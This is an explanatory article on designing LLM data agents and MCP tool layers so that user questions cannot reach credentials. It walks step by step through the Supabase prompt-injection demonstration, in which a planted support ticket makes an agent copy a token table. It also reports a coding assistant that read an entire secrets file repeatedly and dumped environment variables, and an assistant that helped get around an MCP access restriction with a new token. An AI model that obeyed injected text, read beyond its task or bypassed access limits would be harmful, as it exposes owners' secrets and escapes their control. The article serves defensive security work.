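# Tool access for LLM data agents: keeping credentials out of reach of user questions

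## What does it mean that no route leads from a question to a credential?

An analytics agent is a language model that answers questions about an organisation's data. The model cannot open a database itself, so it writes requests, and ordinary software carries them out and returns the results. This repeats until the model has enough to answer. Engineers call each kind of request a tool, and the software that offers and executes the tools is the tool layer. Because company data requires a login, some part of this system has to hold credentials, such as passwords, API keys, access tokens or connection strings (single lines of text containing a database's address, user name and password).

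Anyone who can type a question can influence what the model requests, and so can anyone whose writing the model reads while it works. The system should give these people answers without giving them a credential. A route is a sequence of permitted steps that begins with a question, or with text the model reads along the way, and ends with a credential in the answer or in the model's context. The context is all the text the model receives: the question, its instructions and every tool result.

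Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* calls it the de facto standard for connecting agents to business tools; the current version dates from 28 July 2026. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among three kinds of program: hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application the user sees, and it keeps the conversation and coordinates the model. Clients run inside the host, and each talks to exactly one server. Servers offer the tools; one might provide access to a database and another to a file store.

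Under the protocol's design principles, a server receives only the information it needs, and the full conversation stays with the host. This separation can also keep a database server's password from the model, because the password can be stored in the configuration of a separate process. The model cannot inspect that configuration unless a tool lets it, such as one that reads files on the same machine.

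### One question, step by step

For example, an online retailer might have a database with four tables of original records: `orders`, `customers`, `support_tickets` and `integration_tokens`. The `integration_tokens` table stores an API key for the retailer's payment provider. The database also has a summary table, `daily_sales(day, region, orders, revenue)`, with one row of totals per region per day. On Wednesday 7 October 2026, a manager asks how revenue in the north changed last week.

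1. The host places the question in the context, next to its standing instructions and a list of tools. The list came from the server in reply to a `tools/list` message. As the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specifies, each entry has a name, a description and an input schema, which is a machine-readable statement of the arguments the tool accepts. Suppose the retailer's server offers a single tool, `get_sales(region, from, to)`.
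2. The model writes a call to `get_sales` with the arguments `north`, `2026-09-21` and `2026-10-04`. That covers two full weeks, since a change needs something to compare with.
3. The client sends the call to the server in a `tools/call` message. The server checks the arguments and inserts them into a query that its developers wrote in advance:

```sql
SELECT day, revenue FROM daily_sales
WHERE region = :region AND day BETWEEN :from AND :to
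ORDER BY day;
```

4. The server logs in to the database with the user name and password from its own configuration, and runs the query.
5. The database returns fourteen rows. The server sends them back as text, and the host adds that text to the context.
6. The model adds up each week, finds (say) 84,000 and then 92,400, and answers that revenue rose by 10%.

The database password matters only in step 4. The model supplied a region and two dates and needed fourteen figures in return. The retailer could change the password overnight, on both the server and the database, and the model would do the same work the next morning.

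*Turn* (2026), which describes a programming language for agents, applies this observation to API tokens. When a program requests access to the payment company Stripe, it receives a value that holds only the provider's name. The runtime, the software that executes the program, loads the real token when it sends the web request. In the developers' tests, printing the value showed the provider's name and never the token. Credential brokers, trusted services that attach secrets to outgoing requests, provide the same separation for agents built in other ways.

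A credential can end up in the model's context even if the model has no use for it, sometimes because a person puts it there. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) starts its account of exposure with a user who pastes a key into a message or a developer who writes one into a prompt or a tool's configuration. Copies can then spread to conversation history, logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages.

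Tool results can also contain credentials that nobody typed. *SlotGuard* (2026) gives the example of a credential that appears in session logs as part of ordinary tool output. Agents append tool outputs to later turns, so the credential stays in the context and the agent resends it to the model's provider with each new turn.

Error messages need as much scrutiny as data. Under Model Context Protocol guidance, clients should pass a tool's execution errors to the model so that it can correct its arguments and try again. This is sensible for an error about a badly formed date. But if a badly written server copies its connection string into the error text after a failed login, the client will pass the database password to the model too.

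The retailer has a further problem because the payment key is stored as a row in the database. Keeping the server's password out of the context does not protect that row. Suppose the developers replace `get_sales` with a more flexible tool, `run_sql(query)`, and the server's login can read every table. The password still stays out of the context, but a call with the query `SELECT * FROM integration_tokens` returns the payment key.

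### Two guarantees

"The agent is secure" could mean at least two things here, and a system can have one without the other.

- **Non-disclosure:** no sequence of tool calls returns a secret to the model or the user.
- **Non-misuse:** no question makes the system use its credential beyond what the asker may see.

Non-disclosure has a compact statement in terms of sets. Let $p$ be the person asking and let $\sigma$ be any sequence of tool calls possible in that person's session. Write $\mathrm{Out}(\sigma)$ for everything those calls return, error messages included. The set of everything reachable through the tools is then

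$$\mathrm{Reach}(p) = \bigcup_{\sigma} \mathrm{Out}(\sigma).$$

If $S$ is the set of secrets, non-disclosure requires that the two sets have no element in common:

$$\mathrm{Reach}(p) \cap S = \varnothing.$$

The text that the host loads before the first call must also contain no secrets, because a model can repeat a key from its instructions without using a tool.

The important word in the definition is "any". The definition follows *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026), which studies services where several customer organisations, or tenants, share one database. The goal is that every sequence of tool calls, including any an attacker chooses, returns only rows the asker is entitled to. The paper assumes that the attacker controls which tools the model calls and with what arguments. This pessimistic assumption means the guarantee doesn't depend on how obedient, clever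 or easily fooled the model is, so a team can swap in a different model without establishing the guarantee again. They do need to establish it again if they change the tools or the database permissions.

For the retailer, `get_sales` can return days, revenue figures and any error messages the server produces. If those messages contain no credentials, the condition holds. With `run_sql`, $\mathrm{Reach}(p)$ contains everything the login can read, including the payment key.

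A filter that blocks any `run_sql` result matching the key would not protect it, because a query can return the key spelled backwards, or one character per call. $S$ therefore has to include partial and disguised copies of a secret as well as the exact string. A stricter test, which avoids listing the disguises, is whether any sequence of calls would return a different result if the retailer replaced the payment key and changed nothing else. If so, the tools carry information about the key. `get_sales` passes this test, but `run_sql` with the filter fails it.

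The condition also covers sequences of tool calls, because tools that look harmless individually can expose a credential when combined. Suppose the retailer adds `save_report`, which stores a query for a nightly job to run, and `read_report`, which fetches the finished report. The server's own login cannot read `integration_tokens`, but the nightly job runs under an administrator's login, which can. An agent could save a query on that table one day and read the payment key in the report the next.

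Saltzer and Schroeder described this difficulty in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They called the prevention of all unauthorised use a negative requirement, which is hard to prove because someone has to show that every possible threat has been anticipated. Their example was the question "Is there any way that O'Hara could access file X?" Answering it requires checking whether O'Hara has access now, whether he can change the rule that governs access, whether he can change who may change that rule, and so on.

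A small tool layer makes the proof easier. Saltzer and Schroeder described a protected subsystem as a collection of programs and data in which only those programs can access the data and outsiders can only call specified entry points. A server with three fixed queries fits this description if the agent has no other path to the database. A reviewer can read all three queries and list what they return. A server that accepts arbitrary SQL also has an entry point, but the agent can use it to do anything the server's database login permits.

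Non-misuse can fail even when non-disclosure holds. Suppose the manager may see figures only for the north, but the server's login can read all of `daily_sales`. If the model passes `south` as the region, nothing in `get_sales` stops it, and the manager learns the south's revenue. No secret has leaked, but the server has used its login on behalf of someone with no right to the result. Security engineers call this a confused deputy, a program that has more authority than the person it serves and uses the excess because that person or an outsider induced it to.

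Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, locate the decision at the moment of the tool call. On their account a valid credential does not settle the matter. The system has to establish whether the right person authorised this particular action, for this task and within the intended scope. For tools that only read, the corresponding set condition is

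$$\mathrm{Reach}(p) \subseteq \mathrm{Allowed}(p),$$

where $\mathrm{Allowed}(p)$ is the data that $p$ may see. $S$ can be the same for every user of the agent, but $\mathrm{Allowed}(p)$ differs from person to person. Non-misuse therefore needs a reliable way to carry the asker's identity down to the place where the system checks the request. Non-disclosure can do without one if the tools cannot reach a secret for anybody.

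Tools that take actions need a similar limit. If the retailer added `refund_order(order_id)`, the server could attach the payment key itself and the model would never see it. But if a message led the model to call the tool, the refund would still go through. Kenney and colleagues likewise note that keeping secrets out of the context removes many places from which they could leak, but that an agent without secrets can still carry out a destructive operation that its access permits.

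Non-misuse also depends on non-disclosure. Someone who obtains the payment key can use it from their own computer, bypassing the checks in the retailer's tool layer, until the key expires or the retailer revokes it.

### Why an instruction to keep secrets is not a guarantee

Telling the agent in its standing instructions never to reveal credentials is the easiest defence, and it probably prevents some accidents. It does not establish either guarantee, because of how the instruction reaches the model.

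A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, whereas a conventional program keeps them apart. Suppose a customer ends a support ticket with a request to include the contents of `integration_tokens` in the reply. When a member of staff asks the agent to summarise the week's tickets, that request enters the model's context with the rest of the ticket. If the model complies and its tools can reach the table, its reply will contain the tokens. A public demonstration involving Supabase, a hosted database service, followed this pattern.

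This is prompt injection, in which text that reaches the model as data or as a request makes it follow an attacker's instructions. The attack is direct when the attacker types the text into the conversation and indirect when the model reads it in a document, a web page or a database row. The support ticket is an indirect attack, and the person who asked the question did nothing wrong.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. Parameterised queries, such as the one in step 3 above, solve that problem by telling the database which parts are values, which it never executes as commands. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks it quite possible that no one will ever find a similar fix for prompt injection.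 A language model only predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far, and nothing inside it enforces a boundary between instruction and data. He advises judging the worst case as if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools.

An instruction to keep secrets is more text in the same input as the user's question. Baig and colleagues point out that an instruction to request only one hotel's data has no priority over an attacker's text. Training the model to refuse does not make secrecy certain either. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) says that training a model never to do something gives a statistical guarantee that depends on the inputs and the surrounding context.

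Even a good statistical guarantee protects a credential less than it seems to, because one successful attack is enough to expose the key. Suppose the model resists 999 of every 1,000 planted instructions. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers can study what failed and reword it.

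Researchers are working on better ways to separate instructions from data, which would help but not completely solve the problem. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a model that never obeyed commands found in data would still have to use the data in its reasoning. For instance, misleading examples in a tool's description can shape the arguments of a later call without containing any command.

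The alternative is to limit what a successful injection can reach. This applies least privilege, the principle that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (Saltzer and Schroeder). *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) argues for applying it to agents, along with complete mediation, the rule that a system checks every access and not just the first. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, similarly advises that an MCP server's token should reach only what its tools need, and that the operator should enforce that limit without relying on the agent's good behaviour.

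To answer the question about the north, the server's login only needs permission to read `daily_sales`. If it has no other permissions, the database rejects any query on `integration_tokens`, so the malicious ticket fails even if the model follows every instruction in it.

The principle is harder to apply when nobody knows the questions in advance. A conventional application has fixed code, from which an engineer can work out the permissions it needs. Christodorescu and colleagues note that an agent has no such code, only a task in ordinary language that may change from one message to the next. The retailer's manager might ask tomorrow which customers in the north have stopped ordering, and the agent cannot answer that from `daily_sales`. People can reasonably disagree about whether it should be able to read `customers` and `orders`, because that access would allow useful answers but also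 expose personal data. The payment key is a much easier case, because it is hard to think of a question about sales, customers or tickets whose answer depends on it.

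## How have credentials reached agents in practice?

In the documented cases, the credential was in one of four places: a row in a database, a file or environment variable on the machine where the agent ran, the configuration of one of the agent's tools, or the free text of business records such as support tickets. (An environment variable is a named value that the operating system passes to a program when it starts.) A safeguard for one of these places often doesn't protect the others.

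The evidence is uneven. The best-known case is a demonstration, much of the other evidence comes from companies that sell security products, and the largest theft did not involve deceiving an agent.

### A database row: the Supabase demonstration

Supabase publishes an MCP server through which an agent can query the databases it hosts. In mid-2025 a team called General Analysis showed how a customer of an application built on Supabase could obtain its secrets by writing a support ticket. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, quotes the team's description of the set-up, in which a developer works in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The attack runs as follows:

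1. A customer files a support ticket. Part of the message addresses the AI agent instead of the support staff, and tells it to copy the contents of a private table into the ticket.
2. The developer asks Cursor's agent to list the latest support tickets.
3. The agent fetches the tickets through the Supabase server, so the attacker's message enters its context.
4. The agent follows the message and queries `integration_tokens`. The server uses a database role called `service_role`, which is exempt from row-level security, the feature that filters the rows each session can see. The query therefore succeeds.
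5. The agent inserts the tokens into `support_messages` as a new message on the ticket, where the customer can read them.

The customer only needed to be able to write a ticket and read the replies. The developer's agent supplied the rest of the access, so this is a confused deputy problem.

This was a demonstration, not a breach. Willison describes it as a scenario that General Analysis imagined, and Supabase later wrote that no customer had reported a data leak through MCP. The lack of reports is only weak reassurance, because a company would notice such a leak only if it were watching its agent's queries. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, retells the demonstration as an incident involving a developer, which a reader could easily mistake for a real theft.

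Willison calls the three conditions behind the attack the "lethal trifecta": the agent can access private data, it reads text that an attacker may have written, and it can send data back to the attacker. Here the `service_role` login gave access to private data, the tickets contained the attacker's text, and permission to write to `support_messages` gave the agent a way to send data back. Users usually create this combination by connecting several MCP servers to one agent, but Willison points out that Supabase's server could supply all three conditions by itself, as GitHub's had before it.

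Removing any one of the three stops the attack. Supabase's documentation already recommended a read-only configuration, which would have prevented the agent from writing the tokens into the ticket. Willison still considered a read-only connection enormously risky, and there are two good reasons to agree with him.

A read-only agent may still have other ways to send data out. Willison (2026) reports that Ayush Paul found a hole in the tool Claude uses to fetch web pages, although its designers had built it to prevent this kind of leak. A read-only agent can also still read the tokens. They would enter its context, and the host would send them to the model's provider with the rest of the conversation, so they would be disclosed even if the attacker got nothing.

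### How Supabase responded

Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (16 September 2025) accepts that connecting an agent to a production database without further safeguards risks leaking data. It adds that the problem comes from how language models use tools and is not specific to MCP or Supabase.

The company disputed the suggestion that its server bypasses row-level security. It said that the database still enforces those rules, but that a server may operate with higher privileges, as it did in this case. General Analysis had written that the `service_role` login bypasses them. The two statements are compatible, and the result for the owner of the tokens is the same under either, because the rules applied to ordinary logins and the agent did not have one.

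According to the reply, Supabase had wrapped query results in warnings that told the model not to follow commands inside them. Its engineers tested the warnings on weaker models, which are easier to fool, and also experimented with classifiers, models that try to recognise dangerous text. These measures reduced the risk without eliminating it, and Supabase concluded that guardrails alone are not enough. *Systematization of Knowledge* recommends filtering user content for injected instructions before a powerful agent reads it, but Supabase's experience suggests that such filtering may not be enough on its own. The survey also suggests raising an alarm when a support agent queries a token table, since no normal support task requires that. The alarm would probably have caught this attack, but if it sounded after the query, someone would still have to replace the tokens.

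By September, Supabase offered three settings that limit an agent: a read-only mode, a mode that confines queries to one project, and feature groups, which restrict the tools the model can call. It also recommended that users approve each tool call by hand, but warned that people tire of approving requests and that the dangerous part of a request may be outside the visible part of the window. For teams that run the model themselves, it suggested CaMeL, a design in which one model plans the work and another, quarantined model handles untrusted text.

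Supabase planned a production mode that locks down riskier behaviour, access tokens with permissions for particular tools and data, and a server that reuses a project's existing row-level security policies. An October 2025 version of Supabase's *Model context protocol (MCP)* states that users no longer have to generate a personal access token, and the current set-up instructions have the user log in when the client connects. This is an improvement because it takes a long-lived token out of the configuration file. It would not have stopped the demonstration, in which the stolen tokens were rows in the customer's own database.

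Supabase's main advice was to connect agents to development databases or anonymised copies, never directly to production data. That suits a programmer building an application, but it is less helpful to the retailer's manager, who wants last week's actual revenue and cannot get it from a test database. An analytics agent has to read something derived from real records, so its designers need to decide which records to use.

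### A file or environment variable

The next case involved no attacker. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* reports a 2026 observation by NordLayer, which sells security products. A quality assurance engineer asked an AI coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to an access token for GitLab, a service that stores code, and the token was in an environment configuration file.

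The assistant needed that one token, but the file also held production passwords, an authentication token for the internal human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The assistant read the whole file in 10 sessions over three weeks, and each time the file's contents went to an external AI service.

The assistant then started work in a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file. It kept looking and retrieved all of the computer's environment variables, which exposed more passwords. Its output then acknowledged the leak and recommended replacing the credentials, but the external service had already received the original file's contents ten times.

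A tool that reads files normally returns everything in the file, so when secrets are stored together, a task that needs one of them exposes them all. Moving or deleting the file doesn't protect the secrets if the agent can run commands, because the same values may be available elsewhere on the machine. An agent that can only call `get_sales` avoids both problems because it can't read files or run commands.

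NordLayer described a second incident, in which an employee wanted an assistant to read pages from Confluence, the company's documentation platform, but the company's MCP connection appeared to block it. The employee asked whether creating an API token would provide another way in, and the assistant confirmed that it worked. The restriction in the tool layer therefore held only as long as nobody gave the agent a second credential. Similarly, limiting the retailer's server to `daily_sales` would be pointless if staff could paste their own database passwords into the conversation.

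These accounts concern one engineer and one employee, and the company behind them has a commercial interest in the problem. They show that such leaks happen during ordinary work, but not how often. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* reports that researchers have also induced coding agents in automated pipelines to expose secrets.

### A tool's configuration

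The person who sets up an MCP server often puts its credential in the configuration file that tells the client how to start or reach the server. These files deserve separate treatment from other files because every user of the tool has one and developers copy and share them.

Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) describes MCP software that stores long-term credentials in plain-text files, and several ways others could obtain them. A flaw in unrelated software on the same computer may let an attacker read arbitrary files, other users of a shared machine may have permission to open the credential files, and automatic backups may copy them to cloud storage. None of these requires asking the agent a question, though an agent with a file-reading tool provides another way to read them.

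Hush Security, which also sells security products, tried to measure how common the practice is. Help Net Security's *Hardcoded MCP credentials found in public GitHub files* summarises its study, published in September 2026. Hush searched public GitHub repositories for the configuration filenames that major coding agents use, and analysed around 82,000 files. It looked at each credential slot, the place in a file where authentication information belongs. A slot can contain the secret itself or something harmless, such as the name of an environment variable, a reference to a secret manager or a placeholder.

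In 12% of the slots, the researchers found a hardcoded credential, written out in full. Many of these would give a finder wide access for a long time:

- Among the credentials whose scope the researchers could classify, 53% gave access to a whole organisation, account, workspace or database.
- Among those with a defined expiry policy, 80% did not expire by default.
- Of all the hardcoded credentials, 24% were of types that have both broad scope and no expiry.

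The three percentages have different bases, so the first two cannot be multiplied to check the third.

Deleting a credential from a file does not necessarily remove it from the repository, because Git, which tracks changes to code, keeps earlier versions. Hush examined up to seven earlier revisions of each of 7,681 configurations that contained credentials. In 243 configurations, about 3%, someone had removed a secret from the current file but left it readable in the history. Ending that exposure requires replacing the credential at the provider.

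The study relied on GitHub's search, which covers only the default branch of each repository, leaves out forks (copies that other users have made) and caps the number of results per query. Hush therefore calls its figures lower-bound estimates. That is reasonable for the number of exposed credentials but not for the 12%, because the share could be higher or lower in the files that the search missed. The researchers also didn't try to log in with what they found, so some of the credentials may no longer work and some of the strings may not be credentials, although the researchers judged that few were harmless identifiers. Public repositories are also an unusual sample. A company that keeps its configuration private may hardcode passwords more often, because it expects no outsider to see them, or less often, because it has a security team.

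Astrix, another security vendor, analysed over 5,200 public MCP server repositories in 2025. It found that 88% of the servers required credentials and 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, which stay valid until someone replaces them. Only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant an application access without sharing a password.

Agents can also write secrets into configuration files themselves. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the developer for permission before running a command. If the developer chooses not to be asked again, the program saves the exact command, including any password in it, in `.claude/settings.local.json`. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in 104,185 public copies of such files. In 539 of 1,105 affected repositories, Claude had co-authored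 the commit (a saved change to the code) that altered the file. Lakera's *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys* reports that the same files have also turned up in published software packages.

Claude Code tries to keep the file out of Git by adding it to an ignore list on the developer's computer. But that list is not copied with the project, so it does not protect copies on other machines.

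Both studies found that many of these secrets have no recognizable format. Scanning programs search for known formats, such as a provider's prefix followed by a long random string. According to Apiiro's report, two widely used scanners mostly miss a password typed as part of a command, because it looks like any other word. In Hush's sample, 55% of the hardcoded secrets had no format that would identify a vendor. A filter that checks an agent's answers for key formats would miss the same secrets, even if no attacker had disguised them.

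### The free text of business records

People also type credentials into support requests, notes and emails. A customer who cannot connect to a service may include an API key so support staff can reproduce the problem. The message then goes into a table that nobody expects to contain secrets.

The best evidence that thieves consider such text worth searching is a campaign from August 2025. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is a first-hand account by Google's threat intelligence group and its security subsidiary Mandiant. Salesforce holds companies' customer records, and Drift is an AI chat bot that connects to it. The attackers obtained OAuth tokens for the Drift connection and used them between 8 and 18 August to export large volumes of data from Salesforce, without exploiting a flaw in its core platform. SecurityWeek's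 *Hundreds of Salesforce Customers Hit by Widespread Data Theft Campaign* (2025) gives the scale in its title.

The attackers first counted the records of each type, including accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases. They next exported the records, requesting up to 10,000 cases in one query. They then searched the stolen data for passwords, Amazon Web Services access keys, and tokens for Snowflake, a data warehouse service. Google's investigators judged that the campaign's main purpose was to collect credentials.

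On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens. That closed the original point of entry but did not affect the credentials in the exported text, which had different owners and had to be replaced one by one. Larsen and colleagues therefore advised affected companies to search their own Salesforce records for secrets. Their suggested search terms included the prefix of Amazon's long-term keys and plain words such as "password", "secret" and "key".

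The attackers used stolen tokens and wrote the queries themselves rather than misleading an agent, so the incident is not evidence that questions to a chat bot can extract secrets. It does show that a connection with permission to read ordinary business records can be worth stealing for the credentials in them, though the account does not give the number of working credentials the attackers found. The stolen tokens were OAuth tokens, which Astrix prefers to static keys, but OAuth offers little protection if someone steals a token with wide access and uses it before anyone revokes it.

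An agent could reach such a credential without an attack. Suppose one of the retailer's business customers pastes the password for its ordering account into a ticket, and a manager later asks for a summary of the week's complaints. If the agent reads the full text of the tickets, the password enters its context. The agent legitimately needs access to `support_tickets` to answer the question. In the Supabase demonstration, the owner could have withheld `integration_tokens` without making the agent any worse at listing tickets, but here the secret is in the same column as the useful information, and sometimes in the same sentence.

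### Which safeguards cover which location

The main safeguards for a data agent are credential brokers, narrow tools, database permissions and summary tables. Some remove the secret from where it is stored, while others leave it there and keep the agent from reaching it. A backup or a public repository can still expose a password left in a configuration file, even if the agent never reads it. The table shows which locations each safeguard can put out of the agent's reach.

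| Safeguard | Database row | File or environment variable | Tool configuration | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credential broker | Only if the owner moves the secret out of the table and into the broker | Yes, for the credentials it manages | Yes, for the credentials it manages | No |
| Narrow tools | Yes, if no tool returns the row | Yes, if no tool reads files or runs commands | Yes, on the same condition, but the secret stays in the file | Yes, if no tool returns the text |
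| Database permissions | Yes | No | No | Only by withholding the text |
| Summary tables | Yes, if the agent can read no other tables | No | No | Yes, if they contain only figures and fixed categories, and the agent can read no other tables |

A broker would have prevented the repeated reading of the GitLab token if the team had also moved the other passwords out of the file. It would not have helped in the Supabase demonstration, where the agent's own login could read the token table. Database permissions would have stopped that attack but would not have protected the configuration file. Testing can find which of the four locations the agent still reaches, including a forgotten token table or a password in last year's tickets, but it does not remove credentials from them.

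## How can an agent use a service without holding its secret?

Suppose the retailer's manager asks how much the company refunded last week. The payment provider has that figure but releases it only if the request includes the payment key. The agent can decide what to request without having the key, as long as other software adds the key afterwards. A credential broker, which some products call a vault, does this for many services.

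Before using one, the retailer moves the payment key from `integration_tokens` to the broker and deletes the row. It should also have the provider issue a new key, because old backups of the table still contain the current one. The manager's question then leads to these steps:

1. The agent names a connection, `payments`, and describes a request for the refunds between two dates. It has a list of connection names but no keys.
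2. The broker establishes which session sent the request and whether that session may use `payments`. It also compares the request with fixed rules, which might permit only reading, and only from the provider's list of refunds.
3. The broker fetches the key and adds it where the provider expects it, usually in a header (a labelled line that travels ahead of a web request's content).
4. The broker sends the request to the one address that the retailer declared for `payments`. The agent cannot choose another.
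5. The broker returns the provider's data to the agent, and nothing from the request it sent.

The checks in step 2 should be ordinary code, so their result doesn't depend on anything the model has read. Kenney and colleagues recommend checking the host, method, path and format of each request, as well as the tenant, the volume of data and the user's entitlement.

The name `payments` is not a secret, so knowing it must not count as permission to use it. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* has a similar rule for handles, which are identifiers a server issues to track something such as a shopping cart. The server should store each handle under the verified user's identity and reject it when anyone else presents it.

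Brokers of this kind add headers to web requests. Many databases instead use their own network protocols, where one login opens a connection for many queries. For `daily_sales`, the MCP server already acts as the broker, because it holds the password and runs a fixed query.

### Four places to put the secret

To compare the possible places, assume that an attacker controls every tool call the agent makes.

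The prompt is the worst place to keep a secret. *Want AI Agents That Don't Spill Secrets?*, from Auth0, a company that sells login software, gives the example of a tool that sends notifications to phones. The developer made `server_key` a required argument of the tool. The model has to fill in every required argument, so the developer also wrote the key into the system prompt. A user could then get the key by asking what values the prompt contained. The fix is to delete the argument and have the function that executes the call look up the key.

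Developers sometimes try to protect keys with ignore files, which list the files a coding agent should not open. They don't help here, because the developer's own program puts the key into the prompt.

Auth0 recommends keeping secrets in environment variables or a secret manager, and considers them safe even in the same process as the agent if they stay out of the model's context. This is reasonable for an agent whose only tool sends notifications, but wrong for one that can run code, because one line of Python can print every environment variable of its process. Many data agents run code to calculate statistics or draw charts.

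Turso, a database company, describes a compromise for coding agents. Its vault puts the secret in the environment of a short-lived process that runs the agent's command, then replaces each copy of the secret in the output with asterisks. Turso acknowledges that this is not a sandbox, since a command that can read a secret can also write it to a file or send it over the network. The filter also misses altered copies of the secret because it looks for exact matches. The design protects against carelessness, which causes some real leaks, but a misled agent could still expose the secret.

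A separate tool server can protect the secret even if the agent runs code. *Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes an open-source platform that runs the agent and each MCP server in separate containers. Each container has its own files and processes, and the containers share only a local network connection. Agyn puts a secret only into the container that needs it, so code running in the agent's container cannot read an MCP server's secret. Benkovich and Valkov claim that even a compromised model cannot leak credentials, but they develop the platform themselves and report no test of it against attacks.

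Running the server as another process on the same computer gives less protection. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) directs local servers, which communicate with the client through standard input and output, to take their credentials from the environment. On Linux, a program can usually read the environment of any process run by the same user. An agent with a command-line tool could therefore read the server's credentials, unless the server runs under another account or in its own container.

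The fourth option puts the secret in a broker outside the sandbox where the agent's code runs. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which investigates faults in cloud services, works this way. According to Microsoft's *Security Overview*, each agent can run Python and shell commands in a sandbox on its own small virtual machine. A separate identity service issues a short-lived token for each tool call. A network proxy adds the token to the outgoing request, and the system discards the token when the call ends.

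Microsoft describes one case in which a token lasts longer. If the agent's own identity lacks permission for an operation, a user can approve it under their own identity. The system then stores that user's token with the approval and uses the token for the rest of the task.

| Place | What a fully misled agent could read |
|---|---|
| Prompt | The secret, without calling any tool |
| Environment variable of the agent's process | The secret, if any tool runs code or reads the process's files; otherwise only what the tools return |
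| Separate tool server | What the server's tools return, including errors; also the secret, if the agent can reach the server's files or processes |
| Broker outside the sandbox | What the declared services return, including any secret in their data |

The last two options are equally good for an agent with a few fixed tools. A broker becomes more useful as the number of services grows, because the retailer can manage all its keys and rules in one place. With any of the four options, the agent can still make any request the tool layer allows.

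### Tokens that expire and tokens that work in one place

A broker can still fail, and one way to limit the damage from a stolen token is to make tokens expire. If a token lasts ten minutes, a copy found in a log the next day is useless. Expiry does little against an attacker who misleads the agent while the token is valid, since ten minutes is long enough to export a table.

In OAuth, a program often gets new access tokens by exchanging a refresh token, which is a longer-lived credential. The broker should hold the refresh token, because a thief who has it can keep obtaining new access tokens. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends that authorisation servers, which issue tokens, keep access tokens short-lived. It also requires them to replace refresh tokens regularly for clients that cannot keep a secret of their own, such as programs on a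 user's computer.

Many providers offer only static API keys. A broker can't make such a key expire, but it can reduce the number of places where the key exists. It also makes the key easier to replace, because the retailer has to change only one copy.

The other way to reduce a token's value is to bind it to a destination. The sender can attach the secret only to requests for the declared address, so a misled agent cannot get the broker to send the payment key to an attacker's website. The recipient can check the token's audience, which is the service the authorisation server issued it for, and reject tokens meant for others. With this check, the retailer's email service would reject a token issued for the payment provider, but a thief could still use that token at the payment provider, because most access tokens work for whoever presents them.

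Binding at the sender's end has some gaps. The declared service might reply with a redirect, which is an instruction to fetch a different address, and a broker that follows it without safeguards would send the key there too. Some services also have a test page that returns the headers of any request it receives. If the agent can choose the path, it can request that page and read the key in the reply. The broker should therefore not send credentials when following redirects, and it should restrict paths as well as hosts.

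### Metadata addresses, logs and error messages

An agent that starts with no secrets may still be able to obtain one. Programs on a machine rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft can send a request to the cloud's metadata service at 169.254.169.254. This service describes the machine and often supplies temporary credentials for the machine's own cloud identity. If that identity can read the retailer's database backups, a single web request could expose more than the payment key would.

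The agent doesn't need to run code to make this request. In an Internet-Draft (a working document that anyone can submit to the internet's standards body), Mohiuddin warns about tools that fetch a web address passed as an argument without checking where it leads. An instruction hidden in a support ticket could supply the metadata address.

A rule that searches for the text `169.254.169.254` is a weak defence. According to the Model Context Protocol guidance on a closely related attack, an attacker can get past such rules by writing the address in octal or hexadecimal, using a harmless-looking page that redirects to it, or registering a domain that resolves to a safe address during the check and to the internal address a moment later. The guidance suggests sending outgoing requests through a proxy that blocks internal destinations. The retailer could also give the agent's machine no cloud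 identity, so that the metadata service has no credentials to return.

Secrets also need to be kept out of logs. OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of common software weaknesses, ranks token mismanagement and secret exposure first in its top ten for MCP, a list that is still in beta. It warns that attackers may use prompt injection or debug traces to retrieve secrets from protocol logs or a model's memory. This matters particularly for data agents, because some of them answer questions about logs. If a broker writes the payment key to a log that the agent can search, a user could obtain the key by asking a question.

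Some providers make leaks more likely by requiring the key in the web address. Servers and proxies routinely record the addresses they handle, and many programming libraries include the address of a failed request in the error message. The broker should therefore replace such errors with a short code, such as `provider_unreachable`. Kenney and colleagues advise removing from logs any authorisation headers, cookies, secrets in addresses and signed links (links that grant access by themselves). The log can keep the connection's name, the broker's decision and an identifier shared by related entries, which is enough to investigate most problems.

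### What the MCP specification requires

The protocol's 28 July 2026 version makes authorisation optional, so a server can follow it and still require no login. If a server uses the protocol's login system, several rules limit where tokens can be sent.

The main rule forbids token passthrough, in which a server forwards a client's token to another service. Suppose the manager's client logs in to the retailer's sales server, which then needs data from a delivery company. The sales server must not forward the manager's token, and has to use a separate token from the delivery company's authorisation server. Clients must name the intended server whenever they request a token, and each server must reject tokens issued for a different one.

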